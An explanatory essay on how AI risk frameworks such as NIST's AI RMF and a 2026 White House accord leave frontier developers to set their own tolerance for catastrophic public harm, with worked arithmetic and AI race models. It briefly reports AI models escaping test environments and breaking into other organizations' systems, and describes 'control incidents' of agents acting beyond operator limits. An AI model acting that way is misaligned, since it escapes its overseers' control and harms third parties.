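# Organization-centered AI risk frameworks and catastrophic harm to the public

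## What risk management frameworks ask an organization to do

An AI risk management framework is a written procedure that an organization can follow to find, judge and reduce the harm its AI systems might do. Governments, standards bodies and AI companies have produced them. The best known in the United States is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST is a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and standards but does not regulate companies.

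The AI RMF is organization-centered, meaning that the organization weighs risk against its own objectives and decides how much risk it will accept. This works well enough when a firm's mistakes mostly harm the firm itself, but it is harder to defend for AI systems whose worst failures could kill large numbers of people with no connection to the developer.

### The vocabulary of risk

Risk managers usually use "risk" to mean something closer to a quantity than the everyday sense of a bad thing that might happen. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), the chapter of the AI RMF that sets out its terms, treats risk as a composite of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. Suppose a restaurant on the ground floor of an apartment building has a deep fryer with a 1 percent chance each year of starting a serious fire, and such a fire would do $200,000 of damage to the restaurant. The restaurant's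 expected loss, meaning the average over many years, is 0.01 × $200,000, or $2,000 a year.

The simplest way to combine the probability and size of a loss is to multiply them, but the product doesn't show how large the loss would be. A 10 percent chance of losing $20,000 comes to $2,000 a year, the same as a 1 percent chance of a $200,000 fire. The owner could probably survive the smaller loss several times over, while the fire might close the business for good.

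Risk tolerance is the level of risk that an organization or a society is ready to accept. NIST defines it as readiness to bear risk in order to achieve objectives. The restaurant owner's objective is to sell fried food, and $2,000 a year may seem a fair price for that. Another owner with smaller savings might remove the fryer.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. An automatic extinguisher that puts out four fires in five would leave a 0.2 percent yearly chance of a serious fire, and so a residual risk of $400 a year. The owner should compare this figure with the tolerance when deciding whether to keep frying. NIST notes that residual risk "directly impacts end users or affected individuals and communities".

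Losses often fall on people who had no say in the decision that led to them. Economists call a cost or benefit of this kind an externality. A fire that guts the restaurant may also burn the apartments upstairs. The tenants did not choose the fryer and earn nothing from it, and the owner's $2,000 figure leaves out their losses. Unless a fire code, a lawsuit or conscience makes the owner count those losses, the owner can do every calculation correctly and still buy an extinguisher that is too small.

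### Where the organization-centered form comes from

Companies had systems for managing risk long before they used AI. Enterprise risk management gathers all of a company's risks, from lawsuits to power cuts, into one picture for its executives and board. In *Risk Management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, Schuett (2023) analyzes the European Union's AI law while it was still a draft. He notes that people had already applied the 2017 enterprise risk management framework from COSO, a group of accounting and auditing associations, to AI. He also argues that companies have a practical reason to look beyond what the law requires, because an AI system that the law doesn't classify as "high-risk" can still expose them to litigation or hurt their reputation.

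*Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a current NIST draft, describes how the parts of an enterprise record their technology risks in registers, which feed a single risk profile for the whole enterprise. Senior leaders can use the profile to judge these risks in the context of the enterprise's mission and business objectives. According to *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), the NIST bulletin that announced the draft, this lets organizations express technology risks in "financial, mission, and reputational terms" that executives can compare with the organization's other risks. AI is among the technologies the bulletin lists.

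A common unit helps an executive with a limited budget compare risks as different as a data breach and a factory delay. But it also means that harm to people outside the enterprise enters the risk profile only to the extent that it costs the enterprise money, interferes with its mission or damages its reputation. This may leave out little of that harm for a public health agency, whose mission is to protect the public, but it can leave out much more for a company.

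Much of this practice is based on the standard ISO 31000, which the International Organization for Standardization last revised in 2018. ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. The effect can be good or bad, so a missed opportunity counts as well as a loss. The standard defines risk management as "coordinated activities to direct and control an organization with regard to risk". NIST quotes this definition in the AI RMF and advises organizations to include AI risks in their enterprise risk management.

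Safety specialists tend to start from harm instead. Schuett proposes reading "risk" in the European law as the probability of harm combined with its severity, where harm means any adverse effect on health, safety or fundamental rights. He warns that there are competing definitions and no general agreement on this one. Under ISO 31000, a toy maker's uncertain sales are a risk, but they fall outside Schuett's definition. A toy that could choke a child is a risk under his definition whether or not the maker suffers any consequences, whereas ISO 31000 counts it through its effect on the maker's objectives, which in a responsible company include children's safety. NIST draws on both approaches. Its chapter on risk covers harm to individuals, communities, society and the planet, and leaves the organization to manage that harm.

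Whichever definition an organization adopts, risk management is iterative. As Schuett reads the European draft, a provider identifies what could go wrong, estimates how probable and severe it would be, and evaluates whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, the provider adds safeguards and repeats the process until every risk is acceptable. Better tests and data improve the estimates but do not determine how much risk is acceptable. Two companies with the same estimates and safeguards can stop at different points because they tolerate different levels of risk, and the process does not show which of them stopped too early.

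### The NIST framework

Congress called for the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory led the work with companies and public bodies. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) lists the stages of consultation as a formal request for information, a concept paper, two drafts open to public comment, three workshops and many smaller meetings. NIST released the finished version on 26 January 2023.

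NIST presents its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) as voluntary and suitable for organizations of any size, in any sector, with any use of AI. The OECD's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), an entry in its catalogue of national AI policies, also classes the framework as non-binding. Effective risk management depends on accountability, culture and incentives inside the organization, but NIST states that using the AI RMF alone will not provide the appropriate incentives.

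The working part of the framework, called the Core, consists of four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. NIST divides each into categories and subcategories of things an organization should have done. Govern applies to all of the organization's AI work and covers its policies, its lines of responsibility, and who has the authority to stop a project. The other functions can apply to one system at a time, such as software a hospital is considering to flag urgent X-rays.

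- Map: the hospital writes down what the software is for, who will use it, and whom a missed tumor would hurt.
- Measure: it tests how often the software misses one, and whether it does worse for some patients than for others.
- Manage: it decides in the light of those results whether to go ahead, which checks to add, and what staff should do when the software fails.

At the last step, the hospital needs a risk tolerance to compare the results with. Medicine has many outside rules that help set one. Where an industry has no such rules, NIST leaves the organization to define a reasonable tolerance.

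NIST's AI RMF advises that if an AI system presents unacceptable levels of risk, for instance because "catastrophic risks are present", development and deployment should cease in a safe manner until the risks can be sufficiently managed. The passage does not define "catastrophic" or assign anyone outside the organization to decide when to stop.

NIST is now revising the framework. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a set of slides from March, lists the revision among the agency's tasks under that plan. As of early December 2026, NIST had not released a new version, so version 1.0 remains current. None of the topics marked for removal concerns who sets the risk tolerance, though NIST could change more than the plan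 requires.

NIST has built on version 1.0 of its framework with profiles, which adapt it to a particular technology or sector. The project's main web page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, lists a generative AI profile from July 2024 and an April 2026 concept note for a critical infrastructure profile.

### Why federal documents now say "super intelligence"

NIST's latest work uses different terms. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" (White House, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026). The order's stated reason is that the new term better captures the technology's promise and advancing capabilities (quoted in Kitson, *Trump signs executive order banning the term ‘AI’ in favour of ‘SI’*, 2026).

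So far, only the wording has changed. The order covers new letters, websites, reports and policy documents, and leaves existing statutes, regulations and contracts as they are, according to the law firm Wiley (2026) in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*. Under the order, super intelligence (SI) includes AI as federal law already defines it. That could change, because the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, got 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

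Researchers already used "superintelligence" to mean an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain, so the new label is easy to misread. Federal documents now also use the term for ordinary software. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, applies it to fraud detection and customer service in a framework for bank examiners (OCC, 2026). NIST shortens it to "SI" in *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which announces a report on AI incidents, and in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which seeks comments on a draft about uplift, the extra ability a person gains from an AI system's help. The AI RMF keeps its name for now. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page that the agency last edited the day after the order, has the new term as its heading but still lists the "AI Risk Management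 Framework" underneath.

### Catastrophe and the question of who decides

Most of the risks an organization handles with the AI RMF will be serious for the people involved but limited in scale, as with the hospital's X-rays. A societal-scale catastrophe is harm so large that most of it falls on the public, such as an event that kills a thousand or more people.

Discussions of how AI could cause a catastrophe usually focus on a few routes. A model could give someone the expert help they lack to make and release a biological or chemical weapon. It could help attackers break into the computers that run power grids, hospitals or water supplies and disable them long enough for people to die. Or people could lose control of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. That would be a far larger version of what NIST, NSA and CISA (2026), in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness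 and Response*, call a "control incident", in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and compromise the limits their operator set.

A city can use its fire code to limit the risk from the fryer, and the owner's own tolerance matters only within those limits. Under an organization-centered framework, the developer decides how much risk is acceptable. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, have written safety frameworks with limits they chose themselves. If one of them chooses badly, it may lose money, damage its reputation or go out of business, but most of the people killed in a resulting catastrophe would have had no part in the choice.

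## How to tell whose losses a framework counts

A reader can usually tell whose losses a framework counts from details such as a definition, a list of harms or a sentence about who gives approval. The opening pages seldom show this, because nearly every organization says there that it cares about the public. A reader can find the answer by asking five questions.

1. How does the framework define risk? If risk means an effect on objectives, it matters whose objectives they are. If risk means the probability and severity of harm, the harm can fall on anyone.
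2. Whose harm does the framework list? A list that includes the public tells staff to look for harm outside the organization, though not how much weight to give it.
3. Who sets the tolerance? Some texts state a limit. Others leave a blank, and then the tolerance belongs to whoever fills it in.
4. Who decides that the residual risk is acceptable? This may be someone other than the person who set the limit. A city can write a fire code and still let restaurant owners certify their own kitchens.
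5. What happens when the risk passes the limit, and who checks? The consequence might be a halt, a fine, a memo to the board or nothing. The checker might be an employee, a contractor whom the organization pays, or an official who can walk in unannounced.

It helps to ask these questions in this order, because a narrow answer to a later question can undo a broad answer to an earlier one. For example, a company can include harm to society among the risks it looks for, then decide on society's behalf to accept that harm.

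The AI RMF, NIST's October 2026 draft on enterprise technology risk (SP 800-221r1), and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence differ a good deal on the early questions but hardly at all on who decides. The Accord is a voluntary safety commitment that President Trump and executives of six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

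| | AI RMF (2023) | SP 800-221r1 (2026 draft) | White House Accord (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of risk | Probability and size of an event's consequences | Effect of uncertainty on objectives (wording of the 2023 edition) | None |
| Whose harm it lists | Individuals, groups, organizations, society, the environment and the planet | The enterprise's own, in money, mission and reputation | Names dangers, such as chemical threats, but not victims |
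| Who sets the tolerance | Existing rules where there are any, otherwise the organization | The enterprise's leaders | Nobody, which leaves it to each company |
| Who accepts the residual risk | The organization | The enterprise's leaders | Each company |
| What happens past the limit, and who checks | Development and deployment "should cease"; no outside check | Leaders adjust the response; the enterprise monitors itself | The company fixes "issues"; an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee check that controls work |

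### The blank in NIST's framework

The AI RMF does well on the first two questions. NIST's definition of risk does not mention the organization's objectives, and its list of who can suffer harm runs from individuals to "society, the environment, and the planet". NIST also reminds organizations that a system can harm people who do not use it, a group that would include nearly everyone who died in a societal-scale catastrophe.

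The passage on risk tolerance returns to the organization. NIST first states that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", then defines tolerance as readiness to bear risk in order to achieve objectives.

Asking how much risk someone is ready to "bear" makes sense when that person faces much of the risk and gets the benefit, as when she drives to her job on an icy road. When a developer releases a model that could help someone start an epidemic, the developer gets the revenue, but people it will never meet bear most of the risk. The developer's readiness to take that risk is very little evidence of whether those people would accept the same tradeoff.

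The passage gives outsiders a weak say in risk tolerance. NIST writes that legal requirements can influence tolerance, as can policies and norms from system owners, organizations, industries, communities or policy makers. It lists owners and communities together without ranking them. A town that wants a lower limit than a system's owner does has no claim under the framework to get one.

NIST also expects risk tolerances to vary with an organization's priorities and "resource considerations". This is sensible for an organization's own losses, since a start-up can reasonably take chances with its servers that a bank would not. It makes less sense when the public would bear the losses. Two developers with equally dangerous models could expose the same city to different levels of risk because one has less money for safeguards.

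Two sentences near the end of the passage bear on the third question. In the first, NIST tells organizations to follow existing regulations and guidelines on risk tolerance. These include "organizational" requirements as well as those of a sector or profession, so a company's own policy seems to qualify. In the second, NIST says that where no guidelines exist, "organizations should define reasonable risk tolerance". It gives no test for "reasonable" and does not say to whom the tolerance should seem reasonable. The rest of the framework applies only after the organization has chosen its tolerance, as a way to manage risks against it and document the process.

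NIST concedes that a risk management framework may be "not yet readily applicable" where people have not resolved how to specify a tolerance for AI risk. Catastrophic risk from frontier models seems to be such a case, because experts disagree widely about the probabilities and there is no long record of accidents to learn from. But NIST does not name the contexts it has in mind or suggest what an organization should do instead.

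NIST had fair reasons for not setting a limit on acceptable risk. It wrote the framework for every kind of organization and every use of AI, and a limit strict enough for software that reads X-rays would be absurd for software that recommends films. NIST also has no power to enforce a limit, and leaving it open lets a body with more authority set one. If Congress set a maximum acceptable risk of catastrophe, an organization that followed the AI RMF would have to adopt it, and NIST would not need to revise the framework. The objection to the missing limit is therefore much stronger if the framework is the public's only protection from a frontier developer's risks than if it is one layer of a larger system.

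While NIST was drafting its framework, the think tank Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the research organization Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) objected to how much it left to each organization's own view of risk. The ACLU is usually concerned with civil rights rather than catastrophe, but the same objection applies there, because a job applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool has no say in how much risk the employer tolerates.

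### NIST's instruction to stop

NIST comes closest to setting a limit itself when it advises stopping where risk is unacceptable, in the chapter's discussion of prioritizing risks. It gives three examples: significant negative impacts are imminent, severe harms are already occurring, or catastrophic risks are present.

The last example is much broader than the other two, imminent impacts and ongoing harms, which most people would recognize. A catastrophic risk need only be "present", and a risk can be present for years while nothing goes wrong. Read literally, the sentence means a developer should stop whenever there is a real chance of catastrophe, however useful or profitable the model may be. On that reading, NIST did prescribe a very low tolerance for the worst harms.

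A developer could easily avoid that reading. Suppose it estimates that its new model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of helping someone kill 10,000 people, an average of one death a year. One executive argues that a catastrophic risk is present and the company must stop. Another replies that the chance is remote and that filters on the model will block most attempts, so the company is already managing the risk. NIST offers no number or procedure that would settle the argument. The second executive could also quote NIST's warning, earlier in the same part of the chapter, that trying to eliminate negative risk entirely "can be counterproductive in practice".

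The organization makes every judgment the instruction depends on. It decides whether a possible harm is big enough to be catastrophic, whether the risk of it is present, and, if it stops, when it can manage the risk "sufficiently" to start again. An honest organization with good information may get all of this right. But the instruction does least to restrain the developers that most need it, since a company inclined to take the risk is also likely to conclude that the condition has not been met.

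On the fourth question, NIST calls on the provider of a system to document the residual risk. It expects this to make the provider consider the risks fully and to inform end users about them. This protects users, who can read the document and decline to use the product, but bystanders have no such choice. If the model in the example helps someone release a pathogen, the people who fall ill are no better off because the developer's customers were told about the risk.

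On the fifth question, the framework is voluntary and provides for no outside inspector. A developer that continued despite a catastrophic risk would be going against NIST's advice but would face no consequences under the framework. The sentence may still be useful to people inside the company. A worried engineer or board member can point out that the government's own guidance lists catastrophic risk as a reason to stop, so those who want to continue have to explain why.

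### Objectives and people in the European debate

International AI standards share NIST's tendency to focus on the organization. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house science service, found this soon after the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. The JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* sets out what the Act needs from technical standards, which European standards bodies were then drafting. Once the EU has approved one of these standards, a high-risk AI system built to it is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the Act.

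If the standard defined risk by its effect on the company's objectives, a company could obtain that presumption by protecting itself. The JRC found that existing international work tends "to focus on protecting the objectives of organisations using AI". It saw "fundamental differences" between that focus and addressing the risks AI systems pose to individuals, and it wanted standards for the Act to address those risks.

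The final Act defines risk by harm, much as Schuett had proposed for the draft, and its rules for high-risk systems protect the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals. Defining risk by harm can lead to the opposite conclusion from defining it by an organization's objectives. Suppose a university uses software to grade its entrance exams, and the software wrongly fails 1 in 200 good candidates. The university still fills every place with able students, so it may meet all its objectives and never notice the error. Under the Act's definition, the risk is serious because those candidates lost places they had earned.

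The JRC wanted drafters to add to the organization-centered standards a view centered on the AI system as a product. It suggested standards under other EU product safety laws as a reference, though even those would need additions because they were not designed to deal with fundamental rights. It also wanted requirements that a company can pass or fail. Documents that contain only guidance and recommendations cannot support the legal presumption, so a text in the style of the AI RMF would not qualify, regardless of which harms it listed.

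The European approach still leaves companies some decisions about how much risk to tolerate. The JRC expected providers to show through testing, with suitable metrics and thresholds, that their safeguards work. It doubted that a standard could set the accuracy threshold for every high-risk system, and asked instead for explicit criteria that providers must follow when they choose a threshold and justify it by the risk to other people. The request for these standards also left out the obligations on general-purpose models, which include frontier models. European standards bodies have since drafted a risk management standard in response to criticism of this kind, and the Act places separate duties on developers of general-purpose models.

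### How the public drops out of a risk register

SP 800-221r1 describes how an enterprise can compare its technology risks with its other risks, so it would be unfair to fault it for not protecting the public. It matters because AI risks pass through the process it describes. NIST published the draft on 22 October 2026 and is taking comments until 7 December.

The draft revises a 2023 edition by Witte and eight colleagues that answers the five questions plainly. The 2023 edition takes its definition of risk from the White House budget office, and the wording is the same as in ISO 31000. Under this edition, public and private enterprises alike manage risk primarily to safeguard their mission, finances and reputation. Finances include net revenue, capital and free cash flow, and reputation includes the trust of stakeholders. The enterprise's leaders state its risk tolerance and its risk appetite,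 a broader term for how much risk it wants to take on, and those statements guide the response to each risk.

Witte keeps the same orientation in the 2026 draft and still measures losses in terms of money, mission and reputation. NIST lists better coverage of "risk capacity" among the changes, a term that usually means the most risk an organization can absorb. A limit set at that level protects the enterprise from ruin, but the public might want a much lower limit, or might not care whether the enterprise survives.

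Following one risk through both NIST documents shows the effect. Staff at the developer in the earlier example use the AI RMF to map what their model could do, and they write down 10,000 possible deaths. Then, as NIST advises, they bring the risk into enterprise risk management by entering it in a register. They list lawsuits and lost sales in the financial column, the withdrawal of the product under mission, and the loss of customers' trust under reputation. They combine these entries with hundreds of others into a profile for the board, where the deaths appear only as a cause of the company's losses. Once a disaster is bad enough to put the company out of business, the entry would be nearly the same whether 10,000 or 10 million people would die.

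An enterprise can do better within this process, for example by writing public safety into its mission. The 2023 edition also lists safety among the types of risk an enterprise faces. But an enterprise that records only what the three units require will still have followed the guidance. A drafter could fix much of this by adding a column for losses outside the enterprise, measured in their own units, such as deaths and injuries. The board could still accept the risk, but it would have to see those figures first.

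### The White House Accord, layer by layer

The Accord deals specifically with frontier models, so a limit on catastrophic harm would most likely appear there. It has one page of text and one page of signatures from Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a news agency report on webindia123, gives its title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Mascellino reports that Trump called the Accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves, and notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements.

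The text begins with the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". This largely answers the third question. The signatories then commit to four layers of controls and audits.

The first layer is the company's internal controls. Under the Accord, as quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), companies must "monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models during training and deployment". Alignment here means, roughly, whether a model does what its developers want. The monitoring covers areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Monitoring can reveal that a model is able to guide a novice through making a pathogen, but the Accord sets no level of ability at which the company must hold the model back.

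The same layer also contains the closest thing in the Accord to a limit on harm. Companies must ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This rule prohibits a model behavior rather than requiring a control, and an outsider could in principle tell when a company had broken it. But it covers only one kind of harm, and only when the access is unintended, presumably by the company. It does not cover a customer who uses the model to plan a chemical attack.

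The second layer is an internal team that checks that the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended" and makes sure the company remedies any issues. Here the Accord's focus shifts from harm to whether the controls work. In the restaurant with the deep fryer, a careful employee can test the extinguisher every month and confirm that it works as its maker intended, but it may still be too small to save the apartments upstairs. The Accord does not define an "issue" either. If a developer regards a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of 10,000 deaths as acceptable, its internal team has no issue to report as long as the controls keep the risk at that level.

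The third layer is an independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company. This improves on the AI RMF, which has no outside check, and an outsider is more likely than an employee to report that a control exists only on paper. But the Free Press Journal's text gives the auditor the same task as the internal team, to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended". An auditor could find that every control meets this standard at a company that had chosen a reckless risk tolerance. The company also picks the auditor, since the Accord asks it to "partner with" one.

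The fourth layer is an independent committee of the board of directors. It oversees the people who run the controls, receives reports from the internal and external auditors, and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find. It is the layer with the authority to question whether the company's tolerance is too high, though the Accord does not require it to. Directors ordinarily owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. Some AI companies have charters that let directors weigh the public's interests as well, but that protection comes from the charter, not from the Accord. None of the four layers sends the auditor's findings to a regulator or to the public.

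So no layer sets a level of acceptable harm, and only the rule on hacking limits what a model may do. Still, the recent failures showed a need for working controls. Mascellino connects the language on hacking to disclosures by three signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organizations' systems without authorization, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents in which models went beyond their test environments. Recognizing that these controls had failed doesn't require a theory of societal risk tolerance. An auditor who checked whether the test environments were sealed might have prevented some of the incidents.

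The signatories and their critics disagree about how much more should follow. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, says the Accord makes industry self-regulation Washington's formal response to the failures. He reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it but stressed that it was only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks credited the president with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices. They could agree on a common limit at these meetings, but the companies creating the risk would still be setting it for themselves.

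The Accord's signatories also wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to webindia123. A statute could make the audits compulsory and punish companies that skip them, which would greatly strengthen the answer to the fifth question. But if Congress enacted the four steps as they stand, each company would still decide how much risk to the public its controls should allow.

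## How far an organization's own calculation understates a catastrophe

A company that sets its own risk tolerance could still choose one that suits the public. The argument that it probably won't has three premises:

1. A company that judges risk against its own objectives accepts a risk when it expects to gain more from it than it loses.
2. In a societal-scale catastrophe, most of the loss falls on people outside the company.
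3. Laws, customers and conscience make the company count only part of those people's loss.

The conclusion is that the company will accept a higher risk of catastrophe than it would if it counted the whole loss.

By definition, outsiders suffer most of the loss in a societal-scale catastrophe, but whether a company ignores that loss is open to dispute. Some executives care about strangers for the strangers' own sake and would turn down a profitable risk to them. A company may also have selfish reasons to count nearly all of the public's loss, and then its risk tolerance would be about right. So it matters how much of the loss a company leaves out and how much extra risk it accepts as a result.

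### The arithmetic of safety spending

Suppose a firm is deciding how much money, c, to spend on safeguards for a new model. With no safeguards, the probability of a catastrophe is p0. Each extra dollar removes the same fraction of the risk that remains, so the early dollars do the most good. After the firm has spent c, the remaining probability is

p(c) = p0 · e^(−kc)

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718 and k measures how effective the spending is. If X is the loss the firm counts, the firm wants to make c + p(c) · X, its spending plus its expected loss, as small as possible.

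It should keep spending as long as another dollar saves more than a dollar of expected loss. Another dollar lowers the probability by k · p(c), which saves k · p(c) · X. The firm therefore stops when k · p(c) · X equals 1, and the probability it leaves is

p = 1/(kX)

The residual risk a firm accepts does not depend on the starting risk p0, so a firm with a more dangerous model spends more on safeguards but stops at the same residual risk. That risk is inversely proportional to the counted loss X. A firm that counts a tenth of the loss therefore accepts ten times the risk it should, while one that counts 90 percent accepts about 11 percent more than it should.

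The firm spends ln(k · p0 · X)/k on safeguards when k · p0 · X is greater than 1. Otherwise, even the first dollar of safeguards costs the firm more than it saves, so the firm spends nothing and the risk stays at p0.

Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. Let p0 be 1 percent and k be 1 per $1 billion, so that each $1 billion removes about 63 percent of the remaining risk. Let the catastrophe's total cost to everyone be $10 trillion, the value of a million lives at $10 million each. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) uses the round figure of $10 million per life to explain how people trade small risks of death against higher pay.

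| Loss the firm counts | What it spends on safety | Probability of catastrophe it leaves | Expected loss to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 trillion | $4.6 billion | 0.01% | $1 billion |
| $1 trillion | $2.3 billion | 0.1% | $10 billion |
| $100 billion | Nothing | 1% | $100 billion |

The firm that counts $1 trillion instead of $10 trillion saves $2.3 billion on safeguards but adds $9 billion to everyone's expected loss. The choice in the bottom row is correct in the firm's own terms, because a 1 percent chance of losing $100 billion costs it $1 billion on average, and spending $1 billion on safeguards would prevent only about $630 million of that.

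The tenfold figure depends on how risk falls as spending rises. If doubling the spending always halved the risk, a firm that counted a tenth of the loss would spend about a third as much as one that counted all of it, and accept about three times the risk. Nobody knows the actual relationship for frontier AI, so these multiples are only illustrations. But as long as spending lowers risk, a firm that counts less of the loss never ends up with less risk than one that counts more.

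### Why the counted loss stops near the firm's worth

A firm's own loss, like the entry in the risk register, stops growing once a disaster is bad enough to ruin the firm. A firm worth $1 trillion, including the value of its future profits, can lose only $1 trillion, whether a disaster costs the world $10 trillion or $100 trillion. In legal terms, the firm is judgment-proof for the part it cannot pay, so liability for that part does not deter it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) warned that harm from AI might be too large for a company or its insurer to cover, and predicted that companies would invest too little in preventing it.

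Dividing the loss to everyone by the most a firm could lose gives a rough estimate of how far the firm underweights a catastrophe. For a $10 trillion disaster and a firm worth $1 trillion, the estimate is a factor of 10. This is a minimum for a firm that considers only its own losses, because it may expect to lose much less than its full value. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), private actors have fewer incentives to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace to their source. For example, someone who makes a pathogen might use two companies' models, a few textbooks and a friend's advice, and investigators might never work out which of them mattered.

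A firm can be visibly cautious and still not be cautious enough. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) shows this for ordinary security breaches, with a model of a firm that decides how much capable AI to deploy. In the model, outsiders' losses from a breach are a multiple of the firm's own. If outsiders lose nine times as much as the firm, the firm counts only a tenth of the damage. Its own losses may already lead it to deploy less AI than it would if there were no breaches, but once outsiders lose anything, the best level for society is at or below the one the firm chooses. A developer that holds back a product for safety reasons is therefore counting some of the loss, but may not be counting enough of it.

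*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes the same point about catastrophic risk without a formal model. It argues that firms capture the private gains from frontier development, but that the price of releasing or scaling up a model does not include the costs of a possible catastrophe.

### How rivals push the risk higher

The arithmetic above assumes a firm with no competitors, but real developers have them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that in September 2026 Dario Amodei called for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up, and that the heads of other AI companies soon voiced support. One obstacle, according to the paper, is that a company may expect its competitors to keep going while it holds back.

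*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is an early mathematical model of this problem. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

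A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e now stands for enmity between teams. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Suppose all n teams have the same safety level and one considers lowering its own by a tiny amount, ε.

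- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s · e to it, so it gains ε · s · e/µ.
- If it wins, which happens one time in n, its AI is more likely by ε to cause a disaster. That costs it ε/n.

Teams keep cutting safety until a further cut would bring no net gain, which happens at s = µ/(en). The probability of disaster is then 1 − µ/(en), or zero when µ ≥ en.

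With µ and enmity both at 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five. Halving the enmity lowers the risk to zero for two teams and 60 percent for five. With enmity back at 1, the risk for two teams rises from 50 percent to about 67 percent if each team knows its own capability, because a team that knows it is weak has little hope of winning unless it skimps on safety.

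These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. The model also leaves out harm to the public. A team gives a disaster the lowest value on its scale but still takes the risk because it wants to beat the others. Rivalry therefore adds to the problem of uncounted losses, and it would be a problem even if a developer could harm only itself.

Rivalry can also make a firm's own safeguards look useless. A firm that expects rivals to go ahead may count only its marginal risk, the risk its model adds to what would exist without it. Suppose five developers have equally dangerous models, and releasing one or more of them creates a 1 percent chance that someone will cause a catastrophe. Each developer expects the other four to release theirs and correctly concludes that its own release adds no risk. All five release, and the public faces a 1 percent risk that no developer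 includes in its assessment. In the spending formula, this lowers k rather than X. The firm may count the whole $10 trillion, but its spending does nothing to reduce the probability.

Polborn analyzes a general case in which the least restrained competitor alone determines the chance of catastrophe. A more careful competitor gives up some of its chance of winning without making catastrophe less likely. As a result, all the competitors adopt the same level of restraint, and the one that cares most about winning determines which levels can last. If a technical lead is decisive enough, they all drop their restraints, even when each values victory far less than it fears catastrophe.

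Polborn's work gives conflicting results on how the number of competitors affects the danger, so it would be unwise to base a policy on that number alone. In his earlier work, two competitors are the most dangerous number, because with more of them a small advantage is less likely to decide the contest. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. The firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and splitting the same resources among more firms shifts them toward speed and makes disaster more likely.

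### Separating the rivalry from the uncounted harm

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much of the danger comes from rivalry between labs and how much from harm the labs ignore. He models the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose how much of their computing power to use for making their AI more capable, and going slower gives safety research more time. A catastrophe caused by any lab wipes out the stakes of all three, so each lab bears only a third of the hazard it creates.

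Gan compares the labs by how large a cut in risk they would require before delaying another month. He measures risk as accumulated hazard, which is close to the probability of catastrophe when that probability is small. If a common rule bound all three labs, they would wait a month for a cut of 0.25 percentage points. A lab that acts alone and counts a third of the hazard would require 0.75 percentage points. If the labs also compete for a commercial prize, the required cut rises to 8.3 percentage points.

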